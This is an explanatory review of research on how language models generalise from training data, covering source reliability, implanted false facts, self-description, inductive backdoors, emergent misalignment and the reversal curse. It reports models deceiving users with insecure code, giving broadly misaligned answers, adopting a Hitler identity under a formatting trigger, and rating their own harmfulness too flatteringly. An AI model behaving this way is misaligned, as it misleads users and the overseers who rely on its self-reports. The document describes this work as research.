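Nothing in the training data conflicted with the chatbots' descriptions, such as the one saying that Pangolin spoke German. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested what happens when a description conflicts with a pattern of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which an assistant refused to give medical advice but helped with broken objects. They also trained it on statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations.

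They compared this model, M, with a model D that had trained only on the conversations. Refusals began with "Sorry" and helpful answers with "Sure", so the effect of a description was

s × [log(p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry)) − log(p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry))],

where s is +1 if the description called for advice and −1 if it called for refusal. A positive result means that the description moved the model in the direction it stated. Over 20 runs the average was 0.58, with a margin of error of 0.36. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from a 1% chance of helping to a 3% chance. By the usual conversion it is smaller still, since a shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would turn 1% into just under 2%. In practice the assistant went on refusing.

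In another experiment, the models wrote short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Separate statements said that teachers in a country missing from the profiles, such as Italy, were nearly all women. The average shift toward women, in log-odds, was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 for the largest, which has over 400 times as many weights. A shift of 0.52 would raise the share of women among Italian teachers from 20% to about 30%, while a model that followed the statements would give about 90%. Llama-2 models shifted more, and the model with 7 billion weights shifted more (1.46, or roughly 20% to 52%) than the one with 13 billion (0.99).

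Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had only learned that the word "female" often appears near "Italy". They wrote descriptions that named the country's big cities instead of the country, or that used "women" and "men" instead of the words in the profiles. The effects shrank but mostly remained, so the models were picking up some of the statements' meaning. However, they gave it much less weight than a reader would. Someone who knew that nearly all Italian teachers were women would not describe most of them as men just because French and Spanish teachers usually were.

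### Sources that proved reliable

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model learns which sources to believe, as a human reader does. They used 60 chatbots that two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description without a source, which agreed with one of the outlets. GPT-3 then had to state the task of each remaining chatbot. When TechNews had been right every time, the model gave its version 98% of the time. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model still gave its version 92% of the time, so it mostly followed the more reliable source rather than matching its answers to each outlet's accuracy. When the outlets were equally reliable, it chose TechNews 60% of the time. The test only required the model to repeat a description, not act on it.

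In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. They mainly used Pythia 2.8B, a small, older open model. In the first stage of training, they replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. Other documents defined the aliases, for example identifying "xyz" as Cleopatra. Each definition included one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. One source's definitions always matched the answers, while the other's never did.

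In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. It later answered questions about an alias better if the definition had come from the source with the good record. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger in bigger models. The model had learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions equally well, so it had learned from both sources but made more use of the definitions from the reliable one.

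In some ways this looks like a person forming an opinion of a newspaper. When the good source was right only 95% of the time and the bad source was wrong only 95% of the time, the model was more likely to accept a false definition from the good source than a true one from the bad source. Other results fit the comparison less well. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions from a third source it had not seen before. The researchers can't explain this effect, which disappeared when they ran both stages together.

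The model also seems not to consult a source's record when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it was answering questions, and in the standard version of the experiment the classifier could not tell which source had defined the alias. Their preferred explanation puts the effect in training. Each document changes the weights in some direction, g, and a definition will help with a question to the extent that the two would change the weights in similar directions. The cosine similarity measures this:

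cos(g_definition, g_question) = (g_definition · g_question) / (|g_definition| |g_question|).

The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new aliases, the similarity was already higher for new definitions from the good source. A person can remember reading something in an unreliable newspaper and discount it later. On this account, the model has no such memory to check, so it has to discount unreliable information as it learns.

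### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Newer models and larger training sets produce much stronger effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that you should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

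They then checked whether the model behaved as if the fact were true. Some tests resemble the chatbot experiments, because the model had to use the fact in a kind of task that its documents did not contain. For instance, it should set the temperature to 450°F when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The fine-tuned models usually passed, except on facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The beliefs also carried over from English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, unlike the knowledge in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

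As with Pangolin, variety in the documents mattered. With the total held at 40,000 documents, varied documents were much better than simple paraphrases of one account at getting the model to use the fact elsewhere. The two worked about equally well when the researchers asked about the fact directly.

Putting the false fact in the prompt produced similar behaviour at first, but the behaviour did not last when the model was challenged. When the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, the prompted models often dropped the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. The same happened when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better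 than ordinary prompting, but the model still dropped the facts when challenged over several turns.

Across several families, with models of 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger models held the false facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It sometimes wrote that 350°F was the common advice and then settled on 450°F anyway. If larger models were like more able readers, they should have been harder to convince of a claim that contradicted their earlier training.

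"Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, and that behaviour was inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked what was wrong with a passage. The researchers could also use the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they detected, since training on artificial documents may leave its own traces in that activity.

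### Warnings that the documents are false

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which claims were false. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest. Rewriting the documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference.

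The model could interpret the notices. When the researchers showed it one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, it cited the notice and answered that the document was false. Even without notices, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as obviously artificial, yet training on them still changed its answers. A person who can explain that a page is a hoax doesn't normally end up believing it. People sometimes keep believing things they have heard were false, particularly after many repetitions, but a careful reader who saw a warning on every page would have ample opportunity to discount what followed.

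The training procedure helps to explain the difference. A warning changes what a person concludes from the next paragraph, but for a model in training it is just more text to predict from. Training improves only the model's predictions, whether or not the text is true, and absorbing the claim about cakes helps the model predict the document with or without a warning at the top. The model could in principle learn to make the claim only after such a warning, but nothing in the training data penalises it for making the claim elsewhere.

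This may also explain why source labels worked for Krasheninnikov and colleagues when explicit warnings failed here. Their labels were meaningless strings, but discounting the bad source helped the model predict the answers in its training data. Heeding the warnings didn't improve any prediction, even though their meaning was clear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem when they replaced their labels with "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" definitions than after "is not" ones, but the wording made no difference on questions about that person's life, such as where they had lived.

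Slocum and colleagues found one kind of warning that did work. They fine-tuned a model on conversations that opened with an instruction listing the false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suspect that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. If so, what a model learns from a false statement depends less on whether the text calls it false than on which speaker the model has learned to attribute it to.

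## Do models infer traits and identities that no training document states?

Several experiments suggest that they do, although the effect varies with the model and the form of the training data. In the hidden-city task, the unstated fact was about the world, but it can also be about the model itself, such as what habit it acquired in training. A chatbot normally answers as an assistant, so researchers have tested whether it can describe the assistant's habits and whether scattered clues can change who the assistant claims to be.

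### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a safer and a riskier option, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The prizes varied, but the training answers always took the riskier option. No document described this pattern or called the assistant risk-loving. The researchers then asked the model to describe itself, without giving it any gambles. Evans, the senior researcher, told the podcast AXRP in 2025 that the model used words like "bold" and "risk-taking".

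The project included two other habits, one of which was writing code with security flaws. The second came from a word game in which the model has to get someone who doesn't know there is a game to say a target word, without saying it first. The training conversations left out the moment when that person says the word.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three tests on open models. They either trained small additions throughout the network or made a minimal change to one layer. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained habit.

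| Trained habit | Model | Whole network | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82% | 85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% |

A model could answer some of the questions without describing itself. For example, a model that has learned to pick the riskier of two options could answer "risk" out of the same habit when asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" That explanation works less well for the word game, where one question was about the dictionary definition of the word the model had to get the user to say. Bozoukov and colleagues could also produce nearly all of these self-descriptions by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity.

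The weaker-human view correctly predicts the main result, since someone who had taken thousands of gambles would know that they liked risk. It fits one of the controls less well. When the researchers asked the risk-trained model about "my friend Alice", whom the training data never mentioned, the model tended to call her a risk-taker too. It seems to have learned that choices are risky without learning whose choices they are. When the training data also included other characters with different habits, the model distinguished between them and described only itself as risk-loving.

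A second control tested for more detailed self-knowledge. Some models were trained to take risks only when the prompt began with a greeting, while others were trained with the same greetings placed at random. The researchers asked both groups whether their behaviour depended on an incidental feature of the prompt. The first group gave "yes" a higher probability on average, but results varied between training runs. Evans said the effect might not hold in a different set-up.

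### Whether this is self-knowledge

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the risk result as requiring privileged access to the model's own internals. Evans was more cautious on AXRP, saying that nobody really knows whether the ability is introspective. The pattern is in the training data, so a different model that read the data could also predict that the trained model would be risk-loving.

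*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separates these possibilities for ordinary, untrained habits. The researchers asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each of many subjects when the user pushes back. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact questions. It was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was predicted from the average of what other models said about themselves.

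The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general.

The risk experiment trained in one strong habit and asked about it in general terms. Blandfort and Pawar asked the harder question of which situations would make a tendency stronger or weaker. Their results are compatible with the risk experiment's, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model that can describe one exaggerated habit can describe its behaviour in general.

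### An identity from 90 facts

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested whether a model could infer a whole identity. They assembled about 90 questions and answers on personal matters such as taste in music. Each answer fitted Adolf Hitler but also many other people. No answer named him, and the researchers excluded politics. They then fine-tuned a model to give these answers as its own.

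Evans described the outcome in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. When the researchers asked the model its name, it answered "Adolf Hitler". It also gave the name of Hitler's mother and expressed his views on political questions. No single clue was enough to identify him, so the model must have combined them and then drawn on what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining. A similar experiment worked with American presidents, including early ones who appear far less often in online text.

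Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested a version with GPT-4.1. They asked each identity question 20 times, for 100 answers in all, and had another model judge whether the answers matched Hitler. The share that matched was 71% after two passes through the training facts and 99% after five.

The weaker-human model correctly predicts that the fine-tuned model would recognise the identity, but it doesn't predict that the model would also adopt it, as it did. A person who read the 90 clues might well guess their subject, and Evans thought that even a few might be enough for someone so famous. But that person wouldn't then start answering to the subject's name.

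Because the model learned to give the answers in the first person, it is closer to an actor than a reader. The actor receives some lines without being told the part, works out who the character is and improvises the rest. But an actor knows when the performance is over, whereas nothing in the model's training data marked the answers as a performance. In another version, the Hitler facts made up 3% of the data and were formatted slightly differently from the rest, which was an ordinary training set. That model took on the identity only when a question had the same formatting as the Hitler facts, and otherwise behaved normally.

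### Recognising, adopting and believing

The difference between recognising and adopting an identity is easier to see when the facts are in the context. Berczi and colleagues put the same kind of facts in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt, with no fine-tuning. The model began to identify as Hitler at around six facts, and did so almost every time by 15. But a reader who tried something similar found that Llama's replies often included comments on the exercise, in one case that the user seemed to be putting together a profile of someone. The researchers answered that they had seen this too, and that identities adopted from the context are largely role-play. They had early evidence that fine-tuned identities are deeper.

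Another experiment from the original project shows a larger difference between context and training. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions about birds using names that were common in the 19th century but have since fallen out of use. Some of the models then behaved as if they were living then. When asked for a recent invention, one named the electric telegraph. Evans said that his team found this by accident and that it doesn't happen with every model. Berczi and colleagues saw essentially no change when they instead put up to 90 such examples in the context.

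The weaker-human model is clearly wrong about the fine-tuned models. A person of any ability can learn a list of old bird names without forgetting what century it is. When the models are given the same names in context, they respond much more like a person would.

A model can also adopt an identity without changing what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. Unlike in the Hitler experiment, the prompt told the model whom to play. Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity in 98% of answers. The researchers then had it assert a belief the character would have held that is now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and asked, "Are you sure?" It defended the claim only 14% of the time, and often backed down without leaving the role.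 Nobody has yet shown how the model trained on the 90 facts would do on this test.

### A result that people did not foresee

The work on self-description also led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning roughly how well it behaves as people intend, it gave itself a low score. To check the score, Betley asked it ordinary questions. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis.

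The training data was 6,000 coding requests from users who seemed to be beginners, with answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. The trained model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on a set of questions chosen in advance, and 20% of the time on a smaller set selected because they showed the effect well. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, later found the same effect in other domains and with other training methods.

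Two controls help to identify the cause. A model trained on nearly identical requests, but with secure code as the answers, gave few or no misaligned answers. In the other control, the answers were still insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, and most of the misalignment disappeared. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on whether writing it deceived the user.

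Before publishing, the researchers surveyed AI and safety researchers, asking them to predict the outcome without revealing that they already had a surprising result. Evans said on AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". He called the survey small and, as with his informal questions about the hidden-city experiments, gave no numbers.

The weaker-human model would probably have failed to predict this too. People who take a narrow, shabby job don't usually become cruel at home, so someone imagining the model as an employee would expect it to write bad code but otherwise behave normally. In hindsight, a different human comparison seems to explain both the main result and the control. A programmer who secretly sabotages a beginner's work is probably not a nice person, while one who supplies flawed code for a class may be. But if imagining a person can explain either outcome,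 depending on which person one imagines, it can't predict which will happen.

Some later results also fit the second comparison badly. *Position* (2026), a critique of human-like interpretations of such experiments, reports fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on scatological tastes and 4% in an earlier study that used flawed code. Terrible taste in films is weak evidence of bad character, but Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that recommending the worst film may be the most harmful thing a malicious assistant can do when someone asks for one.

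The form of the training data matters more than we would expect if models were judging character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell by about half on average when harmful advice was rewritten as code, and insecure code as advice, with the content unchanged. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on relevant documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The speaker seems to matter here, as it did in the false-fact experiments.

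Emergent misalignment also seems to involve more than role-play. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged a version of Llama that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, it defended false claims 56% of the time, far more often than the models playing historical figures did. It defended true claims only 35% of the time.

Such a model's description of itself is only partly reliable. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made GPT-4.1 models misaligned by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on correct answers. Across 15 models, those that behaved more harmfully generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.79. But after retraining, the models' average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell only from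 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

### Forecasts with and without a person in mind

Researchers can now predict some of this spread without imagining a person. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

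where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of topics. The constants were similar enough across models that a line fitted to four of them typically explained about two thirds of the variation in the fifth. This requires data from earlier training runs, which the people in the survey did not have.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured how the other traits changed. They then tried to predict these changes from the correlations between similar traits in people. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. Predictions based on the same training in the other models had a correlation of 0.71. The human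 data was therefore of some use, but the predictions from it were in the wrong direction for some pairs of traits. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

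## What is the reversal curse, and why does it happen?

The reversal curse means that a model trained on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may be able to say what Hawthorne composed, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. This seems to happen mainly because training a model to predict B after A does not necessarily make it any more likely to predict A after B.

The usual shorthand, "A is B" and "B is A", is slightly misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. Snow is white, but not everything white is snow. A fair test uses the proper inverse of each relation, such as "child of" for "parent of", and descriptions that fit only one person.

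### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named the effect and ran the best-known test of it. They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions of celebrities, and divided the facts into three groups of 30. One group always gave the name first, and another the description first. The third gave both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be stated in either order. With 30 wordings for each fact and order, the training set contained 3,600 short documents.

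The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and tested it with new wordings. The table shows how often the largest version gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

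A model could fail this test and still have learned something, if the right name had become more probable but not probable enough to be the model's answer. The researchers therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any run. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more probable on average. If language models learned like weaker humans, the right name should have been at least slightly more probable than a random one.

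Berglund and colleagues also tried varying the training settings, switching to Llama 7B, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero each time. In another experiment, they trained Llama models on instructions that paired invented questions with answers. The models answered correctly over 80% of the time when the instructions had mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time when they had mentioned the answer first, which the researchers attributed to chance.

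### Real people and ordinary pretraining

The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people, without fine-tuning. They asked it to name the mothers and fathers of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

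Berglund and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the 33% overstates how often GPT-4 answers correctly. Elsewhere they report 28%, which may be the average over all the attempts. The two directions are also not quite comparable, because they asked the reverse question only about pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid identifying private individuals, but that can't fully explain the gap, since Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

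This test can't establish the cause, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on. They suspect the text contained few sentences that name the parent before the celebrity, which is plausible for people known mainly for having a famous child.

Two other groups found the same asymmetry at about the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When the biographies were reworded in enough different ways, the models could say where a named person was born or worked. But they scored virtually 0% when asked to name a person from details such as birth date and birthplace, whatever the model size or training method. The only exception was when the training data put some of these details before the name. Because these models were trained from scratch, the curse is unlikely to be a side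 effect of fine-tuning a model that has already learned other things.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much individual training passages affect what a model writes, using models with up to 52 billion weights. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. Passages in the opposite order had far less influence, and seem to have helped only by making the name more probable. Similarly, when models translated from English to Mandarin, passages with the Mandarin first had little effect. The estimates depend on several approximations, but they concern ordinary pretraining text.

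### Reversing a fact in the context

Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a celebrity's description in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 almost always reversed it correctly. Even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, scored at least 96.7%.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods more systematically, mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on the same celebrity dataset or placed the whole dataset in its context. They then gave the model descriptions and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right name than to three wrong ones.

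The model was nearly perfect with the documents in the context. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would give 25%, because it always preferred the names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description was. The hidden-city result was the opposite: fine-tuning did better than putting the documents in the context.

The gap was smaller on a dataset of comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model still did better with the comparisons in context than after fine-tuning on them, but Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the nonsense words may have interfered with its reasoning over a long context.

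Another dataset described a connected system of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with invented words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, though fewer than giving the model the facts in context. The researchers think that related facts may give the model another way to reach the answer. With real words, for example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might connect eagles with birds more easily if it has also trained on "eagles have wings". The curse is therefore strongest for isolated facts, such as an invented person's only achievement.

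Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's in-context reasoning to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model the training documents in its context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the expanded data did about as well on the celebrity reversals as one given the documents in context, and it did better on some other tests.

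### Multiple-choice questions

Models can also often answer reversed questions that list the possible answers. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the celebrity facts and asked for names with and without four options to choose from. The table gives results for two of the models. The scores without options measure how many of the correct words appeared in the answer. With four options, guessing would give 25%.

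| Model | Order in training | Naming the person without options | Choosing the name from four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Name first | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Description first | 94.2% | 22.3% |

For facts that gave the description first, Mistral could name the person almost every time when it had to produce the name itself, but did no better than guessing when it had to choose the name from four options.

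Lin and colleagues traced this to a tendency to start from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name, even if the question had given a description. This works for facts learned with the name first, because the model can recall the description that goes with each name in the list and check which one matches. It causes errors on facts learned with the description first, since the model can recall the name from the description but not the description from the name. In one case, a model whose training text credited *Abyssal Melodies* to Uriah Hawthorne wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it, and chose Pendleton.

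The researchers take the success on name-first facts as evidence that models understand that A and B are the same person. A simpler explanation is that the answer options turn a reversed question into several forward ones. The results for description-first facts support this explanation, because a model that had stored the link in both directions should have answered those questions correctly too. The researchers also tried to remove the habit through training, with little success.

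### Reversal in newer models

The largest recent test of reversed questions shows a much smaller gap than GPT-4 had. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. Direct questions asked for the item that came later in the Wikipedia text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. The researchers first checked whether each model could complete a fact when given the preceding Wikipedia text, so that they could set aside facts it had never stored.

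Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had stored. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5's score by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When the researchers offered multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and were easier for nine.

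Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but sometimes fail to recall it, which they compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. However, their multiple-choice results are open to the same objection as those of Lin and colleagues, since a model could start from each option and work forwards. Written reasoning might help in a similar way, by letting a model write down a possible answer and work forwards from it to check it. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Both explanations fit their finding that, in models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not otherwise recall, but a much smaller share of the facts that they had apparently never stored.

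GPT-5 may still have the reversal curse despite the small gap. A fact on Wikipedia probably appears in many other documents too, some of them in the opposite order, so GPT-5 may have learned many of the facts both ways. The test is a good measure of how much the problem matters in practice, but only an experiment that controls the order of the training text can show whether a model can reverse a fact it was trained on in one order.

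In the controlled experiments from 2026 described below, ordinary training still produced almost no reversals. The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, which are much smaller than the leading models of the time, so the results don't show whether the largest models have improved.

### Why the update goes only one way

Suppose the training text is "A B", where A is a name and B is a description. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, −log p(B | A), which is large when the model gives B a low probability after A. The loss has no term for the probability of A after B, so training on this text doesn't directly teach the model to predict the name from the description.

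A model can give unrelated probabilities to B following A and A following B without violating the laws of probability. Bayes' theorem can turn p(B | A), the probability that B follows A, into the probability that A came before B, given that B has appeared. But answering a reversed question requires predicting what comes after B, which is a different prediction about a different piece of text.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out for very simple models. In the simplest, a table of numbers Θ holds everything the model learns. Each word is a vector, and the score for word y after word x is

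score(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y.

The model converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. If each word's vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0, then the score for B after A is just the number in row A and column B. One step of training on "A B" changes the entry for each word k in row A by

ΔΘ(A, k) = η × [1 if k = B, otherwise 0, minus p(k | A)],

where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Every other row stays as it was, including row B, where the model would have to store the fact that A can follow B.

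If a model has a vocabulary of four words and every entry in its table of next-word scores starts at zero, each word has a 25% chance of coming next. Training on "A B" until B's score in row A is 4 points above the others raises p(B | A) to e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%. This training doesn't change row B, so p(A | B) is still 25%.

A real model might do better, because it sees many other facts in both orders and could learn the general rule. Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by training the model on both directions of every pair except one. They also used random vectors, which overlap slightly, so training on one word has a small effect on others. They proved that, with high probability,

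L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε.

Here L(t) is the training loss at time t and L_rev(t) is the loss on the missing reversed pair. The number ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reversed loss stayed above 93% of its starting value.

The researchers proved a similar result, under simplifying assumptions, for a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In experiments, they found the same asymmetry in transformers with several layers. A loss function that treated both orders alike would avoid the problem, but a model trained with it on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

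Berglund and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for large models. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may change its internal representation of A to include information about B. The update depends only on the prediction the model has just made, so it may not add information about A to the representation of B, even though that would help if someone asked about B later.

### Names and the things they stand for

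Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that ordinary transformers can learn reversal if the task does not involve names, so the proof by Zhu and colleagues doesn't show that every transformer must fail. Wang and Sun gave each person and each relation its own symbol and wrote each fact as three symbols, such as one person, "wife" and another person. They trained the models on both directions of some facts and one direction of others, then tested them on the missing direction.

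The researchers scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each of N questions, they listed all the possible answers in order of probability and noted the rank of the right one:

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rank.

A model that always puts the right answer first scores 1, and one that always puts it second scores 0.5. Models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.975, and generally did better when their training data included more people as examples of the rule.

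A difference in set-up may explain why this result seems to conflict with the proof. Zhu and colleagues fixed each word's vector in advance in their simplest model, whereas Wang and Sun let training adjust the vectors over three million steps. Adjusting B's vector when B is the answer can also change the model's output when B is the cue.

They then replaced each person's symbol with a two-part name, like a first name and a surname. Each part belonged to ten different people, but no two people had the same full name. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, however many layers the model had.

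Wang and Sun propose that transformers are bad at binding, a term from cognitive science for combining scattered information into one concept. They divide the problem into two parts, the first of which is inconsistency. A model uses its early layers to recognise a name it reads and its later layers to assemble a name it is about to write, and it may never connect the two as the same person. Balesni, Korbak and Evans guessed much the same about why models could not join two invented facts.

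The second part is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another with a similar name. Suppose α and β are the patterns of internal activity by which a model recognises the names of persons a and b. If both appear in one training step, the model's representation of a changes by

Δa = −η |α|² g_a − η (α · β) g_b,

where g_a and g_b are the directions in which changing a and b would increase the error. The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is a correction meant for b, which leaks into a to the extent that the two patterns overlap. If everyone has a separate symbol, there is no overlap and the second term disappears.

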